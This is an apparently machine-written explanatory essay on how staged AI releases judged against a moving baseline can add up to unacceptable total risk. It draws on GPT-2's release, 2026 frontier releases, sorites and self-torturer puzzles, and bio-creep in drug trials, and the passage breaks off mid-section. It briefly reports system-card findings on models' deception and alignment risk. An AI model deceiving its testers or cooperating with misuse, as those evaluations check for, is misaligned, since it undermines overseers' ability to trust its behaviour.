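# Shifting baselines in staged AI deployment decisions

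## Staged deployment and the baseline each stage is judged against

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system, or a series of systems, in steps, with a decision before each one. A developer might publish a small version of a model first and larger versions later, or let a few organisations use the full model before opening it to the public. Each decision requires someone to judge whether the new release would make things worse than a baseline, the state of affairs they compare it with. In practice the baseline is often the present, meaning the last model the developer approved or whatever is already on the market.

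Earlier releases have already changed the present, however. If each release is allowed to leave the world slightly worse than it was just before, many approvals can add up to a change that nobody would have approved all at once. Ecologists call a similar problem shifting baseline syndrome. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term in 1995 for his colleagues' habit of treating depleted fish stocks as normal.

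### Why developers release in stages

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI published the smallest at once and held back the others because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the largest in November.

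OpenAI used the nine months to study the models. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found the text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI's own staff watched public forums for misuse and saw some discussion of it but little sign of anyone acting on it. OpenAI used what it learned from a smaller model when deciding about the next one. In August it said it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan.

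Staging of this kind replaces one irreversible decision with many smaller ones, and people can correct course between them. That matters most to those who think a powerful enough AI could cause a catastrophe, since nobody could learn from that mistake afterwards. OpenAI made the case in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential and wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It also argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to write rules and people time to work out what they want while the stakes are relatively low.

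A developer's ability to reverse a release depends on whether it has published the model's weights (the file of trained parameters). Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so at each stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI could reconsider only the models it had not yet published. A leak can also end staging early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A model that stays on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it.

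OpenAI later made staging a standing policy, which it calls iterative deployment. In an early account, it described starting with a small user base, as it had with private trials of GPT-3, and checking its InstructGPT models for any loss of safety before release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI reasons that if AI improves steadily, without a sudden leap, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In a ten-year retrospective, OpenAI said the strategy was controversial at first but is now the "industry standard".

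GPT-2's staged release had a final stage, but iterative deployment does not, and this difference matters for baselines. All four GPT-2 models existed before the first release, and in May 2019 OpenAI published sample outputs from each, so outsiders could compare the last stage with the first before the last model was released. With iterative deployment, the later systems do not exist yet, and nobody can work out in advance what the whole series will change.

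### How releases are staged in 2026

The leading developers now stage a release mostly by limiting who may use a model, and for what. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass these to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of approved users can use Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

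OpenAI took a similar approach later in June. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the new model would go first to a small group of trusted partners. McNeal (2026) explained in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that the government had requested this limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access one customer at a time.

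Anthropic made at least six rounds of releases in about seven months. After Mythos Preview and Fable 5, it released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports on their safety tests, is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November.

### Risk and its baselines

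Absolute risk is the total level of risk, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds relative to a stated baseline. Developers often assess marginal risk, and they have a decent reason. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so an absolute probability is hard to pin down even where a comparison between two situations is possible. But a marginal figure tells a reader little without its baseline. Williams and colleagues describe four baselines for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day:

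| Baseline | What the assessor asks | When the baseline moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | How does the model do on this task beside a person? | Slowly, as people's skills and tools change |
| An earlier date | What does the model add to what people had in, say, 2023? | Never, if the date stays the same |
| The developer's previous model | Is the new model riskier than the one before? | With each release by that developer |
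| A competitor's model | Is the new model riskier than a rival's? | With each new model from a rival |

Decision-makers tie a fixed baseline to a single date or version and keep it for all later decisions. They reset a moving baseline before each decision, either to current conditions or to the latest approved version.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It gives the technology of 2023 as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but ChatGPT was already public by then, so the tools of 2021 would be a stricter choice. A post-AI baseline shifts whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. Developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

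OpenAI used a moving baseline for the last stage of GPT-2's release. In the Cornell survey, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one, which had been released in May. OpenAI wrote that the results made it more inclined to publish, because the increase over the 774-million model seemed low. That increase was 0.19 points, while the increase over the May model was 0.84. Solaiman and colleagues also reported that a simple detector's accuracy in telling GPT-2's text from human writing fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest, although a stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest.

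OpenAI still had good reason to judge the largest version of GPT-2 against the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public and would remain so. More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, others had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the largest version would have done little to prevent harms that people could already cause without it. A developer deciding whether to approve a release has good reason to ask what difference that decision will make, and a moving baseline suits that question.

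Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) compared the capabilities of Mythos Preview with those of its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In June the company found that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 used Fable 5 as a reference point. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against what people intend) to be very low, and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. This comparison therefore rests on an earlier one, though Anthropic also ran fresh tests on each model.

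Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as "very low", an absolute judgement, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, a marginal one. The absolute label gives some protection against slow drift, but less if "very low" covers a wide range or if the people who apply it next year mean something different by it.

### The argument in premises

The argument about moving baselines has four premises:

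1. Before each release, the people deciding compare it with the present.
2. The present contains the effects of earlier releases.
3. Each comparison shows a worsening within the tolerance, which is the largest worsening that a single decision accepts.
4. No decision looks at the sum.

Therefore the total worsening can exceed anything that people would have accepted at the start, even though every release passed.

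The argument concludes only that small increases in risk can add up to a total people would have refused. If some releases make the world safer, for instance through better safeguards, the steps partly cancel and the total may not rise. The argument also requires a total that people would have refused, and a series of small steps gives no obvious place to draw that line. Philosophers know this difficulty from the sorites paradox, in which a heap loses one grain at a time. The fourth premise is also separate from the first, since a developer could compare each model with its predecessor and still keep a running total. The argument applies only to developers who make that comparison without keeping the total.

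Williams and colleagues describe a version of this problem that spans several companies, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Several developers each weaken their safeguards a little, and each correctly judges that its own contribution is small, but the total risk rises without anyone tracking it. This version is harder for any one company to fix because no developer controls the others' releases. Even a developer with a clean record may be working from a baseline that its rivals have worsened.

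### Twenty releases

Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident in a given year starts at 0.10%, and a rule lets each release raise that chance by at most a tenth of its current value. These figures are invented, and no one has measured such a chance. If every release raises the chance by the full tenth, it is 0.11% after the first release, 0.121% after the second, and 0.10% × 1.1ⁿ after *n* releases.

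| Release | Yearly chance of an incident | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 10% | 573% |

An assessor with a moving baseline sees only the third column, which is 10% for every release, so every release passes. An assessor with a fixed baseline would have reported a chance about 1.6 times the original at release 5, more than 2.5 times at release 10, and nearly 7 times at release 20. By release 20, an incident expected about once in 1,000 years has become one expected about once in 150 years. If the developer had proposed the whole change as a single release, the increase would have been about 57 times the tolerance.

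The marginal risk of release 20 also depends heavily on the baseline. The release adds 0.06 percentage points to the yearly chance relative to release 19, but the chance is now 0.57 points higher than at the start. The absolute risk is 0.67%. All three numbers are correct, and a developer could publish any of them. The allowed increase also grows with each release, because the rule sets it as a share of the current risk. The first release could add only 0.01 points, while the twentieth can add about six times as much.

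A developer that uses a fixed baseline still has to decide how much increase over it to allow. If the rule had kept its 10% tolerance and measured from the start, it would have stopped the second release, at 21% above the starting point. Few developers would accept that, and it might keep useful systems off the market to avoid a tiny risk. A limit of twice the original chance would have allowed seven releases and stopped the eighth. The example is also a worst case, because each release raises the chance by the full 10%. Had each raised it by 5%, the chance after twenty releases would have been 0.27%. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, twenty releases would take about two years.

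In the example, no model deceived its testers, no company broke the rule, and every test measured the latest increase exactly. More honest developers and more accurate tests would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome, though they are useful for other reasons. Mistakes can still make it worse, and Williams and colleagues consider safety standards more likely to erode where companies misjudge marginal risk.

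### What can change unnoticed

The system, the world around it and the standard people apply can each change while the other two stay the same, so it helps to consider them separately.

A system can change while keeping the same name. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow these safeguards, but the change came between launches. Anyone still relying on a June test of Fable 5 would have been using results from a more restricted product.

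The baseline for releasing GPT-2 changed during 2019. OpenAI already had the largest version in February but withheld it. By November, larger models from other groups were in circulation, so publishing it made less difference than it would have in February. An assessor who looked only at the model would have missed this change, because the model itself was the same.

The standard is the hardest of these to track because it is partly unwritten. OpenAI now describes its original decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, who had worked on the release, disagreed. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that the launch was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. OpenAI explains its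 new view by saying that it used to expect AI to arrive in a sudden leap and now expects steady progress. A standard can also slip without any such explanation, even if its wording stays the same. In the example of the twenty releases, the limit is "at most a tenth" throughout, yet the highest yearly chance it permits rises from 0.11% to 0.67%.

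## Philosophical arguments about sequences of small steps

The argument about moving baselines resembles the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to a collection that is not a heap does not make it a heap. These premises imply that a million grains do not make a heap.

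### The sorites paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives a formal version, in which Φ stands for a vague term such as "not a heap" and α₁, α₂ and so on are a series of cases, each only slightly different from the next.

1. Φα₁: the term applies to the first case.
2. For every *n*, if Φαₙ then Φαₙ₊₁: if the term applies to one case, it applies to the next.
3. Therefore the term applies to every case, however far along the series.

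Philosophers call the second line the tolerance premise. It is a claim about what a word means and is separate from the tolerance in a release rule.

Release decisions fit this form when the people making them rely on a phrase like "acceptably safe". If the first model is acceptably safe, and any model only very slightly riskier than an acceptably safe one is also acceptably safe, then every model in the series is acceptably safe, including the most dangerous. The reasoning also works in reverse. If a model is plainly too dangerous, and a very slight improvement never makes such a model acceptable, then nobody should release any model, however safe. The premise that a very small change in risk never changes whether a model is acceptable supports both conclusions, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

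Most philosophers reject the tolerance premise, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Epistemicists think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can find out what it is. Supervaluationists point out that people could make "heap" precise in many reasonable ways. Each way has a sharp cut-off, so it is true that there is a cut-off, but no number is the cut-off on all of them. Degree theorists hold that each step of the reasoning is very nearly true, and that the small shortfalls add up over a long series. Delia Graff Fara argued that the boundary exists but shifts with the speaker's interests, so a speaker who looks for it never finds it.

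Other philosophers keep the premise and change the logic. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* (2019), describes a system by Elia Zardini in which each inference is valid on its own but a long chain of them may not be. A few accept the conclusion and say there are no heaps.

A decision-maker does not have to settle this dispute before drawing a line. Asgeirsson reports the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires prosecutors to bring a case "within a reasonable time". One day more or less cannot make a delay unreasonable. Yet if many otherwise identical defendants wait for slightly different periods, a court must at some point let one case proceed and dismiss the next. Lawmakers could set a fixed number of days instead, although Endicott warns that an exact rule can be arbitrary too, if it no longer serves the reasons for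 having it. Similarly, a developer can set a ceiling on risk at 0.20% and keep to it, even though nothing special happens between 0.20% and 0.21%.

### Adding up the steps

Much of the argument about releases involves no vague terms. In the example of the twenty releases, every figure was exact, but people failed to add them up. That is not a paradox, and doing the sum corrects it. Vagueness enters only when people ask which release made the risk unacceptable, or replace the figures with labels such as "very low".

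The sum also gives some support to a moving baseline. Let *v*₀ be the overall value of the situation before the first release, with harms subtracted from benefits, and let *vₙ* be its value after release *n*. The total change is the sum of the steps:

*vₙ* − *v*₀ = (*v*₁ − *v*₀) + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + … + (*vₙ* − *vₙ*₋₁)

If every bracket is positive, the total is positive. So a developer whose releases each do more good than harm has left the world better off than it was at the start, even if nobody ever made that comparison.

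This defence requires each release to do more good than harm, which is stricter than most tolerances. A rule that permits any rise in risk below 10% limits the harm from each release but does not require a greater benefit, so over many releases the total harm can exceed the total benefit. The defence also assumes that a single number can express the value of each situation and that people's comparisons follow that number, which they often do not.

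### Why "not noticeably worse" does not carry over

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked readers to imagine someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He then described a row of 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart and has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

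Luce called the structure behind such preferences a semiorder. In the standard numerical form, each option has a value, and a person prefers one option to another only when its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Smaller differences count as ties. To apply this to approvals with invented figures, suppose a reviewer calls one version noticeably worse than another only if it makes over 10 additional serious errors per million uses.

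| Version | Serious errors per million uses | Rise over the previous version | Rise over version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | – | – |
| B | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 52 | 4 | 12 |

D can be noticeably worse than A even if B is not noticeably worse than A, C is not noticeably worse than B, and D is not noticeably worse than C. The relation "not noticeably worse than" is therefore not transitive, meaning that it does not carry over from one pair to the next as "taller than" does. Biostatisticians have found the same problem in a rule for approving updates to medical software.

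"Noticeably worse than" is transitive, however. If D had over 10 more errors than C, and C over 10 more than B, then D would have over 20 more than B. So when two successive comparisons fail, a reviewer can conclude that a direct comparison across both steps would also fail, but when both pass, the reviewer can't conclude that the direct comparison would pass. After three passes, the reviewer knows only that D makes at most 30 more errors per million than A.

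### Quinn's self-torturer

Luce's coffee drinker only ends up with coffee that is too sweet. In 1990, the American philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with higher stakes. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the version in his collected papers, a person agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week, the wearer may try out and compare different settings, and then the dial returns to its previous position. The wearer then either stays at that setting or receives $10,000 to move up by one, and can never move back down.

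The wearer cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Setting 1 therefore seems better than setting 0, because it comes with $10,000, and setting 2 seems better than setting 1 for the same reason. The same reasoning applies at every step up to setting 1,000, where the wearer has $10 million but is in such agony that they would gladly give up the money to return to 0. Their preferences are circular, because they prefer each setting to the one before it but prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000.

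Quinn thought many people were in a similar position, for instance those who like to eat but also care about their appearance. His puzzle matches a series of releases more closely than the heap does, because each step brings a benefit and is irreversible. But the wearer can try out the higher settings beforehand, whereas a developer has no way to try out the world as it will be after twenty more releases.

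### Whether the steps are really harmless

One could resolve the puzzle by denying that every step leaves the wearer feeling the same. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Arntzenius and McCarthy's version of the experiment in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). The wearer tries the settings many times in different orders, describes the pain each time, and then receives a record of how often they used each description. They might call the pain at one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. Since the first and last settings feel very different, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. A wearer who knows this should expect slightly more pain from some steps, and should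 stop when the extra pain is no longer worth the money.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), Voorhoeve and Binmore go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. Suppose two settings feel the same if the wearer gives each possible report equally often at both. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the one before, then setting 1,000 is also painless, but Quinn says it is agony. The argument does not require the wearer to have perfect senses. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, even a meter that shows only whole kilovolts will change from 0 to 1 at one of those steps.

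Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain why the steps seem harmless. A person who compares only two neighbouring settings, one right after the other, may be unable to tell them apart, because the first shock affects how the second feels or because memory blurs the two. The same settings may still feel different when each follows a much weaker shock.

A tester has a similar problem. Detecting the difference between 3.7% and 4% by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 64,000 reports at each setting. If the frequency rose by the same amount at every step, settings ten apart would differ by 3 percentage points, and about 850 reports at each would be enough. So when changes keep going in the same direction, a tester can detect them in a modest test by comparing the current version with an old one, even though a test of that size would probably miss the change from the previous version.

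Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the puzzle remains even if everyone knows exactly what each step does. They give the example of a smoker who thinks that no amount of pleasure from smoking would make up for cancer, but who always prefers to have the next cigarette. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Then the smoker faces the same choice each time, and the next cigarette is never a worse choice than the last. They argue that the standard theory of rational choice requires a person with stable preferences to either always smoke or never smoke. They find this implausible, since someone who has a few cigarettes and then quits seems reasonable.

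This objection matters for releases because risk can accumulate without showing up in a comparison with a fixed baseline. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty releases is nearly 40%. Yet the fiftieth release is no riskier than the first or the forty-ninth, so it would pass a comparison with either. To detect the accumulated risk, the developer would have to combine the risks of past releases with those it expects from future ones.

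### How similarity hides a cost

Even if the wearer accepts that some steps hurt a little, they may still reason that the extra pain is tiny and $10,000 is a lot. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify this as similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. A person using it ignores any feature on which two options are nearly the same and decides on the others. They use another test, such as which feature matters more, only if the options differ noticeably on every feature.

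Their example concerns job applicants, but the same numbers work for three versions of an AI system, each scored for safety and usefulness:

| Version | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the reviewer ignores differences of one point and chooses the safer version when two versions differ by more than that on both features. The reviewer prefers version 2 to version 1 because their safety is similar and version 2 is more useful, and prefers version 3 to version 2 for the same reason. But version 1 is two points safer than version 3, so the reviewer prefers version 1 to version 3. The reviewer has therefore approved two losses of safety in a row despite caring more about safety than usefulness.

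The shortcut is reasonable in most settings, because it saves effort and nobody has arranged the options to exploit it. Tversky did arrange them that way, and his subjects made circular choices. When he told them their choices were circular, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore suspect that many would still feel drawn to the same choices a second time, so they recommend a different way of comparing options.

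Their method uses a fixed baseline. The wearer compares every setting with setting 0 and asks how much money would make staying at 0 just as good as moving there. The wearer might want $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid a move to setting 749, even with the $7.49 million that comes with it. Setting 11 is therefore better than setting 749. Because each setting has one number, the preferences cannot go in a circle. The best setting is the one with the highest number. That setting may be well above 0, so using a fixed baseline does not mean refusing all change.

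Voorhoeve and Binmore add that setting 0 is a poor baseline for judging nearby settings, because the wearer falls back on the similarity shortcut. The wearer should compare those settings with a distant one instead. They also suggest repeating the exercise from setting 1,000 to check that the order is the same. For a developer, this means that which baseline is used matters less than whether it is the same for every version and far enough away for the differences to show.

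### Where to stop

Quinn advised choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it. According to Asgeirsson, Quinn accepted that this breaks with the standard theory, on which people may always change their plans if doing so would better serve their preferences. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers an approach of this kind, which concerns when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends sticking to the plan by appeal to regret. A wearer who planned to stop at 25 but goes on has little reason to think they will stop at 26 or 27, so they can expect to continue to the end and regret it.

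Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this. A wearer who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead gets another payment and a level of pain they can hardly tell from the one they planned. It is hard to see what is irrational about that. A rational person who passes 25 also doesn't have to carry on to 1,000, since they know that 1,000 is unacceptable.

The objection is convincing when applied to a sensible individual, but less so when applied to a company, where the people who set a limit may have left by the time it applies and rivals are pressing ahead. Bratman's prediction that whoever gives way once will give way again may be more accurate for companies. Setting a limit in advance also lets outsiders see when the company exceeds it.

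Tenenbaum and Raffman propose judging the whole series of choices. They call an aim such as writing a book or living a fairly pain-free life a vague project. Such a project takes many small actions, none of which is essential. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't prevent someone from finishing the book, but always reading one more will. On their account, people need to do enough of the right things over the whole period, and they are permitted to act for the project at any moment even if something else looks better then. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The wearer should stop at a point that leaves them with enough money and tolerable pain, though no single point is best.

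To show why the series matters, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has mild back pain. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 to take an injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should accept, even though his pain is at a level where a self-torturer might already have stopped. A step that is reasonable on its own can be dangerous as part of a series, so a developer needs to know how many more releases are likely to follow.

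Another of their examples closely resembles a moving baseline. An amnesiac self-torturer forgets every earlier turn of the dial, thinks the pain comes from an old injury, and does not expect another offer. This person turns the dial each time and ends in agony, but does not seem irrational, because they never had the information they needed. A developer that compares each model only with the last one decides as if it had the same amnesia, but it lacks that excuse because it has records of its earlier releases and is usually planning the next.

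In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson argues that the standard theory can handle this case. He sets aside imperceptible pain and models a case in which each setting adds money worth 5 units, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third. At first the money outweighs the extra pain, so each step is worth taking. The net value peaks at about 33 units at setting 10, where the wearer should stop. If the wearer's preferences are vague, the peak becomes a zone, and they should stop somewhere inside it. The belief that one more step is always worthwhile is then a false tolerance premise, like the one in the paradox of the heap.

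In Elson's figures, the wearer is still slightly better off at setting 15 than at the start, and becomes worse off only at 16. Someone who waits until the total is worse than the starting point has therefore lost everything they gained. Stopping one setting too early or too late loses less than one unit out of 33, so stopping near the best setting matters much more than finding it exactly.

He makes a similar point about delay using the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. One stone never seems to make the difference, so the shepherd can always put off starting. If the cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight, the shepherd can relax for two and a half hours and must then begin. With a vaguer target, there is still a latest time to start, but it is harder to identify. The same may be true of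 safety work that a developer can always postpone until after the next release.

Asgeirsson replies that Elson has changed the case. The tolerance premise about heaps is an extra assumption that one can reject, but Quinn stipulates that each step is better than the last, so anyone who rejects that is discussing a different puzzle. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that moving up always best satisfies the wearer's preferences but denies that the wearer always ought to do it.

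Asgeirsson's reply has some force as a defence of Quinn's puzzle. But if a single number measured the value of each setting, the steps could not all be improvements and still add up to a disaster, so anyone who keeps Quinn's description has to deny that a single number can measure that value. Elson's approach is more useful for releases, because someone has to find out whether the next model will be worth its risks instead of stipulating that it will, and the answer may change as the risks grow.

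### Many people, each taking one step

The self-torturer makes every choice alone, but several companies release AI systems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered harm that many people cause together. He imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn that victim's dial a thousand times, from no pain to agony. Each torturer then switches to pressing a button that turns every victim's dial by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, yet each torturer can say that nobody felt the difference his button made. Edmonds (2025) compares this with crossing a lawn at night despite a sign that forbids it. One walk does no visible damage, but the garden would be ruined if everyone did the same.

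Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. Arntzenius and McCarthy apply their answer to such cases too. If small increases in current do raise the expected pain, each torturer adds about a thousandth of a full torture to each of a thousand people, which on average is as much harm as fully torturing one person. The same arithmetic applies to widely used software, where almost no user would notice one extra serious error per million uses, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 extra errors.

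Kagan (2011) describes the general form of these cases. The results are bad if enough people do something, but it seems to make no difference whether any one person does it. One common answer is that a few of the acts must make a large difference, even if nobody knows which. If every fiftieth act triggers a harm of 50 units, each act has an expected harm of one unit, and a person who ignores that harm misjudges the odds.

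Such a total can build up without anyone acting badly. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the "tyranny of small decisions", using the example of the railway that served Ithaca, New York. Travellers had good reasons to choose cars, buses or planes for most trips, and the railway stopped carrying passengers because too few people bought tickets. It had been the only reliable way in and out of the town in all weathers. The same travellers might have paid to keep it if anyone had asked, but they were only ever asked how they wanted to make each trip.

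The ecologist William Odum borrowed the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" in 1982 to describe environmental damage. He wrote that hundreds of decisions to convert small plots destroyed nearly half of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. He likewise attributed the decline of the Florida Everglades to the addition of one well, canal or road at a time. Odum wanted scientists, planners and politicians to look at whole systems.

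The advice about stopping is harder to follow when different people take the steps. A self-torturer can pick a setting and stay there, but a landowner can't save the coast by leaving one marsh alone. The "boiling frog" problem among AI companies is similar, since limiting their combined total requires an agreement or a regulator.

### Slippery slopes, and when the argument is sound

A slippery-slope argument is a prediction that one decision will make a later, worse one more likely. An argument about shifting baselines does not have to include a prediction, because it can be about steps that people have already taken. People sometimes overlook this difference and dismiss any argument from small steps as a slippery slope.

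In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how such predictions could come true. One mechanism is tolerance for small changes. People have limited time, so they give little attention to a minor extension of an existing policy, and anyone who fights it risks looking unreasonable. A change that opponents would have resisted as a whole may then pass in several parts. Volokh also describes how a first step can make the next one cheaper, as when a city that already has street cameras needs only to add face recognition. A first step can also change attitudes, since people often take what the law allows as a guide to what is right.

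These mechanisms are claims about how people behave, and evidence can support or undermine them. Asgeirsson likewise accepts that a slippery-slope argument can be respectable if it depends on the likely consequences of a decision, but rejects any that depends on the sorites paradox, because every serious answer to the paradox blocks the reasoning somewhere.

An argument from small steps is fallacious if it concludes that a whole series makes no difference because no single step does, or that nobody can stop because there is no natural place to stop. It is also a fallacy to assume that small steps must add up to a large total. For example, if the first release raised the yearly chance of an incident by 0.01 percentage points, and each later release added half as much as the one before, the total rise would stay below 0.02 percentage points however many releases followed.

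The argument is sound when someone can show that the steps add up to more than people would accept, and that nothing in the decision process will stop the steps before that point. The twenty-release example meets both conditions if people would refuse a yearly chance above 0.20% and no rule limits the total.

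## Mathematical models and simulations of repeated approval

Whether small steps add up to a large loss depends on the approval rule and on what people submit. Biostatisticians have studied both, first for drugs and later for medical software. They call it bio-creep when regulators accept each new treatment as nearly as good as the last, until the newest is much worse than the first or no better than a placebo.

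### How much a series of trials can lose

When a proven treatment exists for a serious disease, it is usually unethical to give some patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the proven one. The new drug may be safer, cheaper or easier to take, which can justify a small loss of effectiveness. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the loss is smaller than a set margin, or tolerance. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, warns that a drug can pass this test without being at least as good as its comparator. A large enough trial could even show that a drug is both worse than its comparator and "non-inferior" to it, if the loss is real but within the margin.

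Let *d* be the margin and *eₙ* the effectiveness of the *n*th drug to pass. If each trial compares a new drug with the last one approved, and every trial reaches the right answer, then:

*eₙ* ≥ *eₙ*₋₁ − *d*, and therefore *eₙ* ≥ *e*₀ − *nd*

With a margin of 10 percentage points, three approvals could take a cure rate from 80% to 50%.

Losing the full margin every time is very unlikely, because a trial has to rule out a loss of that size with high confidence. Fleming gives an example in which the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, the margin is 15 points and the trial has 300 patients. A new antibiotic passes only if its measured cure rate is no more than 5.9 points below the standard drug's. Its chance of passing is 2.5% if its true cure rate is 15 points lower, and 18% if it is 10 points lower, which Fleming considers a clinically important loss.

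At those odds, three antibiotics in a row, each 10 points worse than the last, would all pass less than 1% of the time. But if companies tested a hundred antibiotics that were each 10 points worse than the same standard, about 18 would pass, and any of them could become the comparator for the next trial. Fleming warned that lenient margins could let ineffective treatments reach the market after two or three generations of trials. This warning is about what the rules allow, not how often it has happened.

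Researchers can also set the margin as a share of the comparator's effect, often half. The permitted loss then shrinks with each approval, so the effect never quite reaches zero, though it can still become too small to matter. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) considers a case where patients on placebo die or have other serious events at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. If each later drug keeps exactly half the previous drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that ratio falls to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. Everson-Stewart and Emerson count a drug as ineffective at 1.10 or below, so three approvals could be enough to reach an ineffective drug.

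### Simulated drug trials

To find out how often this would happen, Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials, one against placebo and then ten non-inferiority trials. Each trial had 500 patients per group, and a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. They drew the true effects of new drugs at random, varied how good the drugs were on average, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

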